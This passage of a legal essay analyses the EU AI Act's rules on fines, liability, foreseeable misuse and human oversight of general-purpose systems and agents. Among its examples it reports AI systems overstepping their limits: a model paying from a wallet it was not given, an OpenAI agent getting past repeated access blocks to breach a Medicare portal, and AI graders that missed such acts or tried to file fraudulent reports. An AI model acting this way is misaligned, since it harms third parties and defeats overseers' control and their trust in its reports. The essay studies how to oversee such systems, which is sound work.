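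The deployer must send the results of its Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority. That article is not on the list of breaches that carry the Act's standard fines, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend largely on national law. Member states also decide whether and how far authorities may fine public bodies.

### Fines and corrective action

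Providers that breach their duties, including those under Article 14, and deployers that breach theirs under Article 26 face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

If the employer in the example has a turnover of 2 billion euros, it could be fined at most 60 million euros. A small provider with a turnover of 8 million euros could be fined at most 240,000 euros. The maximum depends on a company's size and not on its share of the blame, so the provider's is lower even though its design may have put applicants at risk at every one of its customers. When setting a fine within these limits, the authority must consider the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and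 each company's degree of responsibility in light of the measures it took.

Corrective action may protect more people than a fine. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the software runs on the provider's own servers, the provider could add a one-day hold for every customer in a single update.

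### Compensation under the new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for damage from defective products, including software, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law.

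Most rejected applicants will get nothing from the European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024). It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. An applicant who lost the chance of a job would have to rely on other rules, such as national discrimination law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that in February 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with problems of evidence in AI cases.

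The directive is much more useful to someone with a physical injury. Suppose a doctor uses a fracture-detection system meant for adults on a twelve-year-old, the system misses a fracture, and the child's arm never fully recovers. A court deciding whether the system was defective must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". The Commission's 2022 proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, had "use and misuse", but the final article dropped "and misuse".

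The preamble still covers misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Another passage refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The provider could therefore argue that it did not have to expect the hospital's behaviour, because the hospital broke Article 26 by ignoring the instructions and so did not act lawfully.

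That argument would defeat much of the purpose of the rule, since almost any professional who ignores the instructions for a high-risk system puts the deployer in breach of Article 26. The directive also weakens the argument, because it requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Article 14 explicitly covers foreseeable misuse and risks to health, so it probably counts as such a requirement once it applies to medical devices. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The preamble extends the presumption to products that lack legally required logging, and courts must also presume a defect when a provider refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

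Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. If a defective AI system contributes to a child's injury and the damages come to 100,000 euros, the provider owes the full amount, even if the doctor using the system was mostly to blame. The provider may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, the jury held Tesla responsible for only its 33% share of the compensatory damages.

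An injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the damages. For example, an adult might check a mole with a defective phone app after carelessly ignoring an update that would have corrected the error. If a court put 30% of the blame on the user, it might award 70,000 euros instead of 100,000, but the directive sets no formula. This rule rarely helps the provider of a system for professionals, because the person who misuses the system is usually not the person who gets hurt.

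Reports of misuse can also affect a provider's liability. A provider that can still update its software cannot escape liability merely because a defect arose after the sale, even if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, a provider that learns in June that hospitals are scanning children, and could add an age check but doesn't, will find it hard to defend itself over an injury in September.

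### Shifting the burden through instructions

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could try to make its customers legally responsible for handling its own safety problems. Suppose the provider, at no cost to itself, adds a requirement that two recruiters read every application. If each reading takes three minutes, 4,000 applications would take 400 hours of staff time, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

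The Act limits this by requiring the provider to reduce risks through design before relying on information, and Article 14 requires the system itself to allow effective oversight. Instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and a 300-page manual that mentions automatic rejection on page 212 is unlikely to meet that standard. Under the liability directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

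An unrealistic instruction can also give the provider another misuse to address. If the provider knows that hardly any employer will spend 400 hours reading applications, it can foresee that employers will ignore an instruction to do so, and it has to address this as foreseeable misuse. A useful test is to ask what would still protect applicants if nobody followed the instruction.

These limits protect applicants better than they protect deployers. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, but it doesn't release them from unreasonable instructions. An employer that uses the tool without the second reader is in breach, even if the provider should never have asked for one. An authority might not read the manual until something has gone wrong. Employers should therefore read the oversight instructions before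 they buy, and ask the provider how many hours its other customers spend following them. The Omnibus requires the Commission's future guidelines to cover Article 26, so the Commission could use them to explain what happens when an instruction is impracticable.

### Small deployers

Article 26 contains no exemption for small companies. The Omnibus relaxed the general duty on AI literacy, so companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. However, the Commission stressed in its proposal, published on IPEX, that deployers of high-risk systems still have training obligations. A five-person firm that uses the hiring tool needs a competent overseer just as a bank does, although the firm's maximum fine is lower.

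The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person is trained, has time for it or has ever overturned a result. A small firm could produce better evidence cheaply by keeping a one-page note of the overseer's training and a list of the rankings they have changed.

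Small firms also tend to receive fewer applications. Reviewing sixty at three minutes each takes three hours, which most firms can manage. Competence and independence are harder to arrange, because the only person with the authority to stop a rejection may be the owner, who is also in the greatest hurry to fill the post.

Under the Act, the overseer must be a natural person but need not be an employee, so small firms could share one. If ten firms each fill two vacancies a year with sixty applicants per vacancy, the overseer needs 60 hours a year. At 40 euros an hour, that costs each firm 240 euros a year. The contract would have to let the overseer block a rejection against the owner's wishes, which some owners will not accept. A firm that cannot arrange competent oversight should not use the tool, and with only sixty applications to read per vacancy, it would lose little without the ranking.

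## When a general-purpose system counts as high-risk

An employer can paste job applications into a chatbot and ask it to rank them instead of buying a hiring tool. Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so the chatbot's provider has to design for human oversight only if the chatbot counts as high-risk.

For the uses listed in Annex III, whether a general-purpose system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification call "the only relevant determinant". The provider has to assess it before the system goes on the market. Human involvement doesn't change the purpose, so a chatbot company can't avoid the high-risk class by telling recruiters to make the final decision themselves.

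Foreseeable misuse adds to a provider's duties when a system is already high-risk, but it can't make a system high-risk. A hiring tool whose manual forbids automatic rejection is still high-risk, because its purpose is to rank applicants. But a chatbot is not high-risk if its manual effectively excludes ranking applicants and every other high-risk use. Article 14 then doesn't require the company to do anything about recruiters who use the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, even if that misuse is predictable.

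### Models and systems

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model in OpenAI's GPT series, can perform a wide range of tasks. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model, with an interface and usually some instructions and connections to other software. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The chapter on models has applied since August 2025.

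Article 14 concerns AI systems rather than the models they are built on. One model might power a chatbot, a programming assistant and a hiring tool, and the hiring tool's high-risk status would not extend to the other two. A company that develops a model and also sells a chatbot based on it has to consider both the rules for models and the rules for systems.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

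Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft treats a general-purpose system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's material, including its usage policy, presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, and ranking CVs with a modern chatbot meets both conditions.

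An exclusion has no effect if the provider's marketing contradicts it, and any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch on areas listed in Annex III.

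An exclusion that says only "Do not use this product for high-risk purposes" would probably fail the requirement to be concrete, since few recruiters know what the phrase covers. A ban on all recruitment work would be clearer but broader than necessary. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that schedules interviews or organises CVs in a searchable database can be exempt, and one that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the recruitment category. Scoring, ranking and shortlisting applicants are high-risk even if a recruiter can override the result. If the exclusion named those tasks, recruiters would know what they may not do and could still use the chatbot for other work. The provider would need similar wording for the other uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas.

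Paragraph 12 could still change. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the European Commission published the draft only on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version won't be binding, but Secure Privacy expects authorities to use it as a starting point, so a provider that classifies its system differently should have its reasons in writing.

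### How purpose and foreseeability become circular

The difficulty with paragraph 12 comes from combining four statements:

1. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use.
2. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's own material.
3. Foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose.
4. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable, the intended purpose can include a high-risk use that the provider never mentioned, particularly if that use is reasonably foreseeable.

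Under the Act's definitions, a provider first establishes a system's purpose and then asks what else people will predictably do with it. Paragraph 12 partly reverses this order. A provider needs to know its chatbot's purpose to tell whether ranking CVs is a misuse, but it has to ask whether people will predictably use it that way to determine the purpose.

This isn't a strict contradiction, because no use falls into both categories. Once the purpose includes ranking CVs, ranking them is intended use, not misuse. A provider can also avoid the circular reasoning by starting with its own words and using foreseeability only to interpret the vague ones. If a company advertises "an assistant for all your office work", a customer will reasonably take this to include common office tasks such as shortlisting applicants. If the company clearly excludes that task everywhere, nothing is left to interpret,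 and foreseeability shouldn't be used to add the task back into the purpose.

This seems the best reading, because it relies mainly on the provider's material, as Article 3 does. The draft's wording differs slightly, though, because "in particular" implies that a broad presentation can be enough even for uses that nobody would expect. Taken literally, the draft would treat a chatbot for office work as also intended for assessing asylum applications, unless its provider had excluded that use.

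A footnote elsewhere in the European Commission's draft points towards the narrower reading. Software for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, as long as it doesn't in effect select or exclude the person rather than the proposal. But tender software has a specific purpose, so the footnote is of limited help with a chatbot that can be used for almost anything.

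The legislative history gives critics of paragraph 12 some support. In a written statement for the German parliament, Muller described a test that would have classed a general-purpose system as high-risk whenever its use as a high-risk system was reasonably foreseeable. The member states included a slightly modified version of this test in their negotiating position. The final definition of intended purpose doesn't mention foreseeability, so the Commission is arguably reviving part of an idea that the legislators left out of the definition.

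### One chatbot, three presentations

In each row of this table, an employer pastes the same sixty CVs into the same chatbot, asks it to rank them and gets the same answer. The rows differ only in how the provider presents the chatbot.

| How the provider presents the chatbot | Ranking CVs is | Is the chatbot high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| "An assistant for every task in your business", with no exclusions | Intended use | Yes |
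| The terms of service forbid ranking applicants, but the website offers a template called "Shortlist my candidates" | Intended use | Yes |
| All the material describes a tool for drafting and summarising, and excludes ranking applicants and other high-risk uses | Foreseeable misuse | No |

With the first presentation, the provider has invited customers to use the chatbot for everything, including recruitment, though it may never have thought about that use. The Act classifies the system rather than each conversation, so on a literal reading, an employer that uses the chatbot only to write newsletters would be the deployer of a high-risk system and would have to assign an overseer. The Commission could avoid this by clarifying that deployers' duties apply only when they use such a system for a high-risk purpose.

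The second provider can't rely on its terms of service because its own template promotes the forbidden use, ranking applicants. Deleting the template might not be enough if the website still advertises the chatbot for "any task" without mentioning recruitment. The exclusion would then appear only in the terms of service, and under the draft, the limits should be coherent across all the provider's documents. The exclusion would probably fail, although the draft's wording is open to argument. The provider could easily repeat the exclusion in the manual and on the product page.

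The third provider has no duties under Article 14. Applicants screened with its system are safer than the others only to the extent that recruiters read and obey the exclusion, and experience with older products suggests that many won't.

Paragraph 12 covers how the provider's material describes the product and doesn't require the chatbot to refuse any request. The final guidelines would protect applicants better if they also considered how the product behaves. The exclusion is much more credible if the chatbot declines to rank applicants, or at least warns the recruiter. If it lists the top ten and offers to draft the rejections, an authority could reasonably ask whether the provider meant the exclusion. The authority might even argue that this offer is one of the provider's "statements", which are part of the definition of intended purpose.

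### When the employer becomes the provider

With the third presentation, the provider's duties may pass to the employer. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, explicitly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This doesn't apply with the first two presentations, because ranking CVs is already part of the intended purpose and the employer hasn't changed it. The wording of a website can therefore determine which company has to comply with Article 14.

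It is unclear how much an employer has to do before it has changed the chatbot's purpose. An employer that connects the chatbot to its applicant database, writes standing instructions for scoring and tells all its recruiters to use the result has plainly given it a new purpose. A recruiter who pastes in a few CVs against company policy has misused the chatbot, but it would be hard to argue that the employer has become a provider. Many cases will fall between these two, such as when a manager knows that recruiters do this every week and says nothing. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to clarify when the purpose has changed.

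The employer is often badly equipped for the role, which would require it to assess the system's risks, test its accuracy and design oversight measures for a model it can't inspect. Article 25 generally requires the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A thorough exclusion can therefore free the chatbot company from Article 14 and from the duty to help the employer comply with it. Most employers would do better to use a product whose provider accepts responsibility for ranking applicants, or to read the applications themselves.

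### Responses to the consultation

Business groups warned that the draft could classify general-purpose AI as high-risk (Borak, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, 2026). Before the draft came out, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, had argued that the intended purpose should remain the key factor. In its 15 July response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA objects that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. It asks the Commission to consider usage policies and to give examples of limits that are consistent enough.

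The request for examples is reasonable, since even a careful provider can't tell from the draft whether an exclusion in two documents out of five would count. BSA also proposes keeping a system out of the high-risk class if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. This condition would be too easy to satisfy, because almost every chatbot company could truthfully say its product is "not specifically designed for recruitment" without telling recruiters not to use it for that.

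In September, BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) added that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. BSA concludes that paragraph 12 replaces the intended-purpose test with a "capability test". This overstates the requirement, because a provider can comply by describing and limiting its product consistently, without making the excluded uses impossible.

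BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. That would remove the circularity but might not help providers much, because the preceding sentence already covers any system that its provider presents as broadly applicable without consistent exclusions, and only the reference to foreseeability suggests that some remote uses might not count. Providers would gain more if the Commission kept the sentence and replaced "in particular" with "only".

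BSA's other main argument is that Article 25 already makes the downstream company responsible when it puts a system to a high-risk use. This is persuasive when the provider has consistently excluded that use, but paragraph 12 doesn't make such a provider responsible anyway. The argument is much less persuasive when the provider advertises the use, because a customer who uses the system as advertised hasn't changed its purpose.

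The objection is stronger for components. Suppose a company sells software that only extracts dates and qualifications from CVs, and another company feeds the results into a ranking agent. The European Commission's draft treats the combination as a single high-risk system, which makes sense because a provider could otherwise avoid the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. But paragraph 90 also withdraws the exemption from a component that forms part of such a system. As BSA points out, the first company could then face high-risk duties because of a decision it neither made nor knew about. The Commission could limit the paragraph to components whose providers intended or promoted the combination.

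CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, also wanted clearer rules on who is responsible. Its response, summarised in CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, noted that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider didn't intend this. It asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on a provider's duties. Unlike BSA, CDT Europe thought the draft left too many systems out of the high-risk class, including some for educational assessment, welfare administration and migration management.

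## Specifying the foreseeable misuses of a general-purpose system

If a chatbot counts as high-risk because its provider advertises it for every office task, the provider has to work out how people will misuse it, just as the provider of a hiring tool does. The hiring tool's provider can watch recruiters, search incident records and stop when it rarely finds anything new, but the chatbot's provider could keep finding new misuses for years.

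### Why the list keeps growing

Misuse is use outside the intended purpose, so the purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some uses. If a provider says its chatbot is for "every office task", that arguably includes ranking job applicants and choosing whom to make redundant. Few harmful uses would then count as misuse, but this wouldn't help the provider, because it would have to test the chatbot's accuracy for each intended use.

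Tasks, users and tools also combine. Suppose a hiring tool has one task, four kinds of user and three connected programs, which makes 12 combinations to check. A chatbot with 50 tasks, 20 kinds of user and 30 tools has 30,000. If it can use two tools in the same task, there are 435 possible pairs of tools and 435,000 combinations. At an hour each, ten people working 1,700 hours a year would need more than 25 years. (These figures are invented.)

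Most of the combinations would be harmless, and many would be similar enough for the provider to group. But a provider can't always spot the harmful ones by checking each part separately. A chatbot that only reads a manager's calendar may be safe, and so may one that only writes to applicants, but one that does both might tell an applicant that the interview has moved because of the manager's hospital appointment.

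Some capabilities of a system become apparent only in use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a test in which an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete its task. A list of what the model might do with the tools it was given would probably have omitted this.

New versions of a model cause a similar problem, because a misuse that failed with the old version may work with the new one. The recruitment checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* gives replacing the underlying model as an example of a possible substantial modification. A provider should therefore review its list of misuses whenever the model changes, even if the product looks the same to users.

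### Rare behaviour at a very large scale

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one user in a million does something, 1,200 people do it every week. It is unclear whether such rare behaviour is "reasonably" foreseeable.

The argument for including it is that the AI Act's definition sets no minimum frequency, and 1,200 people a week is far more than most products ever harm. The argument against is that among 1.2 billion users, someone will do almost anything a person could do with a chatbot. If the number of people were enough to make a misuse reasonably foreseeable, every misuse would qualify and the word "reasonably" would have no effect.

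A misuse should count as reasonably foreseeable only if a competent provider could have described it in advance, at least in general terms. A provider can be certain that some users will behave in one-in-a-million ways without knowing what they will do, which leaves it with nothing specific to design for. The scale of use affects how serious the risk is and how hard the provider should look for misuses, but it doesn't by itself make a particular misuse foreseeable.

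Scale also shortens the time during which a provider can plausibly claim not to know about a misuse. If one person in a million behaves in a particular way, a trial with 10,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including anyone who does. After release, about 1,200 people behave that way in the first week. A misuse that was unforeseeable at release could therefore be in the provider's own records within days, although someone still has to find it there.

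Rare misuses left off the list can together pose a large risk. Suppose there are 10,000 such misuses, each involving one user in a million. If no user is involved in more than one, they add up to 1% of users, or 12 million people a week. The provider therefore needs some protection that works even for misuses it hasn't listed.

These numbers are for OpenAI's users as a whole. If a company sold a general-purpose assistant to 200,000 recruiters, a behaviour that one user in a million shows each week would occur about once every five weeks. The company could more reasonably leave that behaviour out unless the harm was severe.

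### Four ways to limit the search

A provider can narrow the permitted purpose by writing down which uses it permits, excluding the others, and building the product to refuse them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. The provider then looks for ways people could misuse the product within its permitted uses and ways they will predictably ignore the exclusions.

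That rule shortens the list very little, because a recruiter may still use the chatbot to rank applicants as long as a person reviews the result. A complete ban on ranking would shorten it more, but consistently excluding that use can also mean that the chatbot is no longer classed as high-risk, so Article 14 no longer applies. Narrowing the chatbot's purpose protects applicants only as far as the product enforces the limits.

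A provider can list categories of harm to people, then work backwards to the behaviour that could cause each one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, takes this approach for the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

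Each category needs someone responsible for it, because a category such as manipulation affects many products and each team could leave it to another. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

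The code's four categories don't cover most of the harms that Article 14 is meant to prevent. An employer that rejects 3,800 applications unread, for example, doesn't cause any of these systemic risks. But a provider could use the same method with narrower categories, such as "someone loses the chance of a job without anyone reading their application". This would cover bulk rejection, a spreadsheet cut-off and methods that nobody has thought of yet. The provider would still need some specific examples, because an overseer can't tell from a category which screen to watch.

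A provider can start by testing what the system can do with the tools that customers will have, then ask who might misuse each capability. It then adds safeguards and repeats the tests when the model changes. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons, including biological ones.

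This approach works best for misuses that require unusual ability. Ranking sixty CVs takes little ability, so a capability test would show that the chatbot can do it, but not whether a recruiter would rely on the ranking without reading the CVs. Tests can also cause harm, as the payment from somebody else's wallet shows.

**Learning from usage data.** The provider samples real conversations, sorts them by topic with software, and checks for uses outside the intended purpose. It estimates how common each one is and adds the important ones to its risk management file. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Software classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. Nearly 80% of use fell into three broad groups: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing.

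Such broad groups show little about misuse, because "writing" includes both a birthday message and a batch of unfair rejections. The study also left out users who said they were under 18 and business accounts, where much of the high-risk use is likely to be. Even a complete record of conversations wouldn't show what a recruiter did with a ranking after copying it into an email.

Searching for one specific misuse is more informative but produces many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and a classifier detects all 1,200 who misuse it in a certain way but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1.2 million people by mistake, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. After correcting for errors, the provider can use the total number of flags to estimate how common the misuse is, but it would need a much better classifier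 before acting against individual users. Reading more conversations to check the flags would also intrude on more people's privacy.

Usage data also arrives only after people have begun to misuse the system. A provider could therefore use categories of harm to decide what matters, test capabilities before release, and use the data to correct its estimates afterwards. Narrowing the system's purpose makes all three steps easier.

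### When two companies each have half of the information

Many hiring tools will run on a general-purpose model from another company. The model's maker knows how the model behaves, and the tool's provider knows how recruiters work, but some misuses are foreseeable only to someone who knows both. Suppose the maker knows that the model tends to overlook material in the middle of a very long input, and the provider knows that busy recruiters paste in 200 CVs at once. Together they could predict that applicants in the middle of the batch will get unreliable scores, which either company might miss alone.

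The company that provides the high-risk tool remains responsible for its compliance, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* notes, even though it depends on the model's maker for much of the evidence.

Article 53 of the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build on their models. It must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them comply with their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about training data. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

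Annex XII doesn't mention known misuses or the results of safety tests. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires the documentation for authorities to include evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. An authority could therefore learn about a weakness that the hiring tool's provider never hears about. The provider can argue that a "good understanding" of limitations requires more than the minimum list, but the model's maker can reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets.

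Article 25(4) is better suited to filling this gap. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The paragraph exempts most free and open-source components, but it explicitly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption, so it clearly applies to them.

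A three-person company may have to accept whatever standard contract the model's maker offers. The EU's AI Office may recommend template contract terms, but using them is voluntary. A useful contract would require the maker to disclose known failures that matter for recruitment and to give notice before it replaces the model. It should also require the tool's provider to report to the maker any misuses it discovers, because Article 25(4) deals only with help for the provider of the high-risk system.

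One item on the recruitment checklist is whether the logs record each use of an external model, including the version and the output. The provider can keep these records by itself. If the scores of applicants with career breaks suddenly fall on a Tuesday, the provider can use the logs to check whether the model changed on Monday.

### Agents and late oversight

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages or using other software. Checking every action in advance would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, but reviewing a week's actions together may come too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* illustrates this with an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision,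 which the leader would never have wanted.

An agent that schedules job interviews could do something similar by offering the best times to whoever replies first. Each offer would seem reasonable, but applicants who care for relatives and answer messages late in the evening would regularly get the worst times. An overseer who approved every invitation might still not notice this pattern.

Misuse can also occur when two agents interact. Suppose the employer's agent asks applicants for missing details, and an applicant's agent replies with whatever raises the applicant's score. Neither the recruiter nor the applicant told an agent to cheat, and the exchange could be over in seconds. To foresee this, the provider of the employer's agent would have to consider products that other companies design and update without telling it.

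Using another AI system as the overseer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Forlini reports that when an OpenAI agent bypassed access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data, the AI model grading its work did not consistently flag this. In a separate case in October 2026, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that graders may have made cheating more common by rewarding it in earlier training. An automated check can still be useful, but a provider has to test it like any other oversight measure.

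### The proposal for anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people do more of the oversight before an agent starts. The person delegating the work writes a "normative agenda", a structured statement of what the agent should do and within which limits. For an agent that schedules interviews, its four parts could look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Example |
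|---|---|
| Purpose | Arrange interviews for applicants whom a recruiter has shortlisted |
| Limits on authority | Read the interviewers' calendars and write to shortlisted applicants, but never reject anyone |
| Considerations | Give carers and part-time workers an equal chance of a suitable time |
| Conditions for handing over to a person | An applicant objects, or one group keeps getting the least popular times |

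The provider has to make the agent follow the agenda. It can do so through training, restrictions inside the agent's software, or outside controls such as blocked network access. The paper recommends combining these methods. After the agent has worked for a while, the person inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts it again. Oversight continues while the agent works, because the agenda also specifies when it must stop and ask.

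The main advantage of limiting a general-purpose system's authority is that it doesn't require a complete list of misuses. If the scheduling agent has no technical means of rejecting applicants, it can't reject them for any reason, including reasons the provider never considered. The considerations are harder to specify. The paper accepts that nobody can write down every relevant value in advance, and relies on repeated inspection to reveal what is missing. Somebody therefore has to experience the first unfair week before the agenda improves, unless a simulation reveals the problem earlier.

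Under the proposal, who should answer for a failure also depends on how it happened. If the person who delegated the work wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the results, they are at fault. If the agenda was reasonable but the agent didn't follow it, the provider must answer. If everyone did their job and harm still occurred, the person who delegated the work owes those affected an explanation but does not necessarily deserve blame. This is a moral account, and the paper leaves compensation and most questions of legal fault to others.

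The paper's scope is too narrow for Article 14. It covers one person supervising one or more agents, but excludes agents that negotiate with each other and institutions that delegate to agents. Employers, hospitals and public authorities are institutions, and the legal definition of misuse includes interaction between AI systems. The paper also leaves open whether writing an agenda could modify a system so substantially that the deployer becomes a provider under Article 25.

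The paper acknowledges that an agenda can become "oversight theatre", with neat documents that change nothing. It also says that deployed agents do not yet appear to meet its conditions. It concludes that deployers should wait if anticipatory oversight is necessary for effective oversight of high-risk agents and developers can't deliver it. This is demanding, but it follows from the legal duty to make oversight effective.

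### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of the Australian government. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent got around the blocks and accessed non-public files in a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It also wrote a file to the server. There was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information.

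The people responsible found out too late to intervene. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the message the next day. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

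OpenAI told the BBC that it had discovered the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity" (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Forlini describes misalignment as a model's failure to follow instructions, or actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI uses the same word in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its September 2026 policy for disclosing such cases. The AI Act, however, distinguishes between misuse of a system and risks that arise when people use it as intended, and misalignment doesn't fit neatly into either category.

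The Act did not govern this incident. The high-risk rules were not yet in force, and the agent was an internal research model, not a product on the market. But a high-risk agent could behave the same way, and its classification would depend mainly on what people had done:

| What a person did | What the agent did | Classification under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for spending figures, as the instructions allow | Got round an access block | Malfunction during intended use |
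| Removed a network restriction that the instructions require, then asked for the figures | Got round an access block | Foreseeable misuse, if predictable, combined with a malfunction |
| Told the agent to get the figures even if the website refused access | Got round an access block | Misuse, because the agent did what the person asked |

The Medicare case is closest to the first row, since nobody is known to have asked for a break-in. It seems better to call it a malfunction than misuse, even though the agent's software may have run without any technical fault. Although the definition of misuse covers interaction with other systems, and the portal was one, misuse is still a kind of use, and the researchers were using the agent for research.

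Article 14 requires oversight whether an agent's behaviour is classed as misuse or malfunction, so the overseer needs the same stop button either way. The classification matters more for the provider's other duties. A provider that called the behaviour misuse could rely on Recital 65 to argue that it didn't have to retrain the model. It might also claim that the misuse was unexpected and leave it out of its incident reports. A malfunction that caused serious harm would be much harder to leave out, because the Act's definition of a serious incident expressly includes malfunctions.

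The repeated blocks were the useful warning sign for the overseer. A provider can make an agent stop and call a person after, say, three refusals from the same website without having to predict an attack on a Medicare portal. Such a rule might have prevented the breach, provided that someone was available to respond and the agent could not get around the rule too. OpenAI's response was broader. Forlini reports that it blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

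### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive in California that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The law firm Tyson & Mendes notes that, according to the complaint, he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. A single user can therefore move from an ordinary purpose to a dangerous one without changing product, account or settings. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them.

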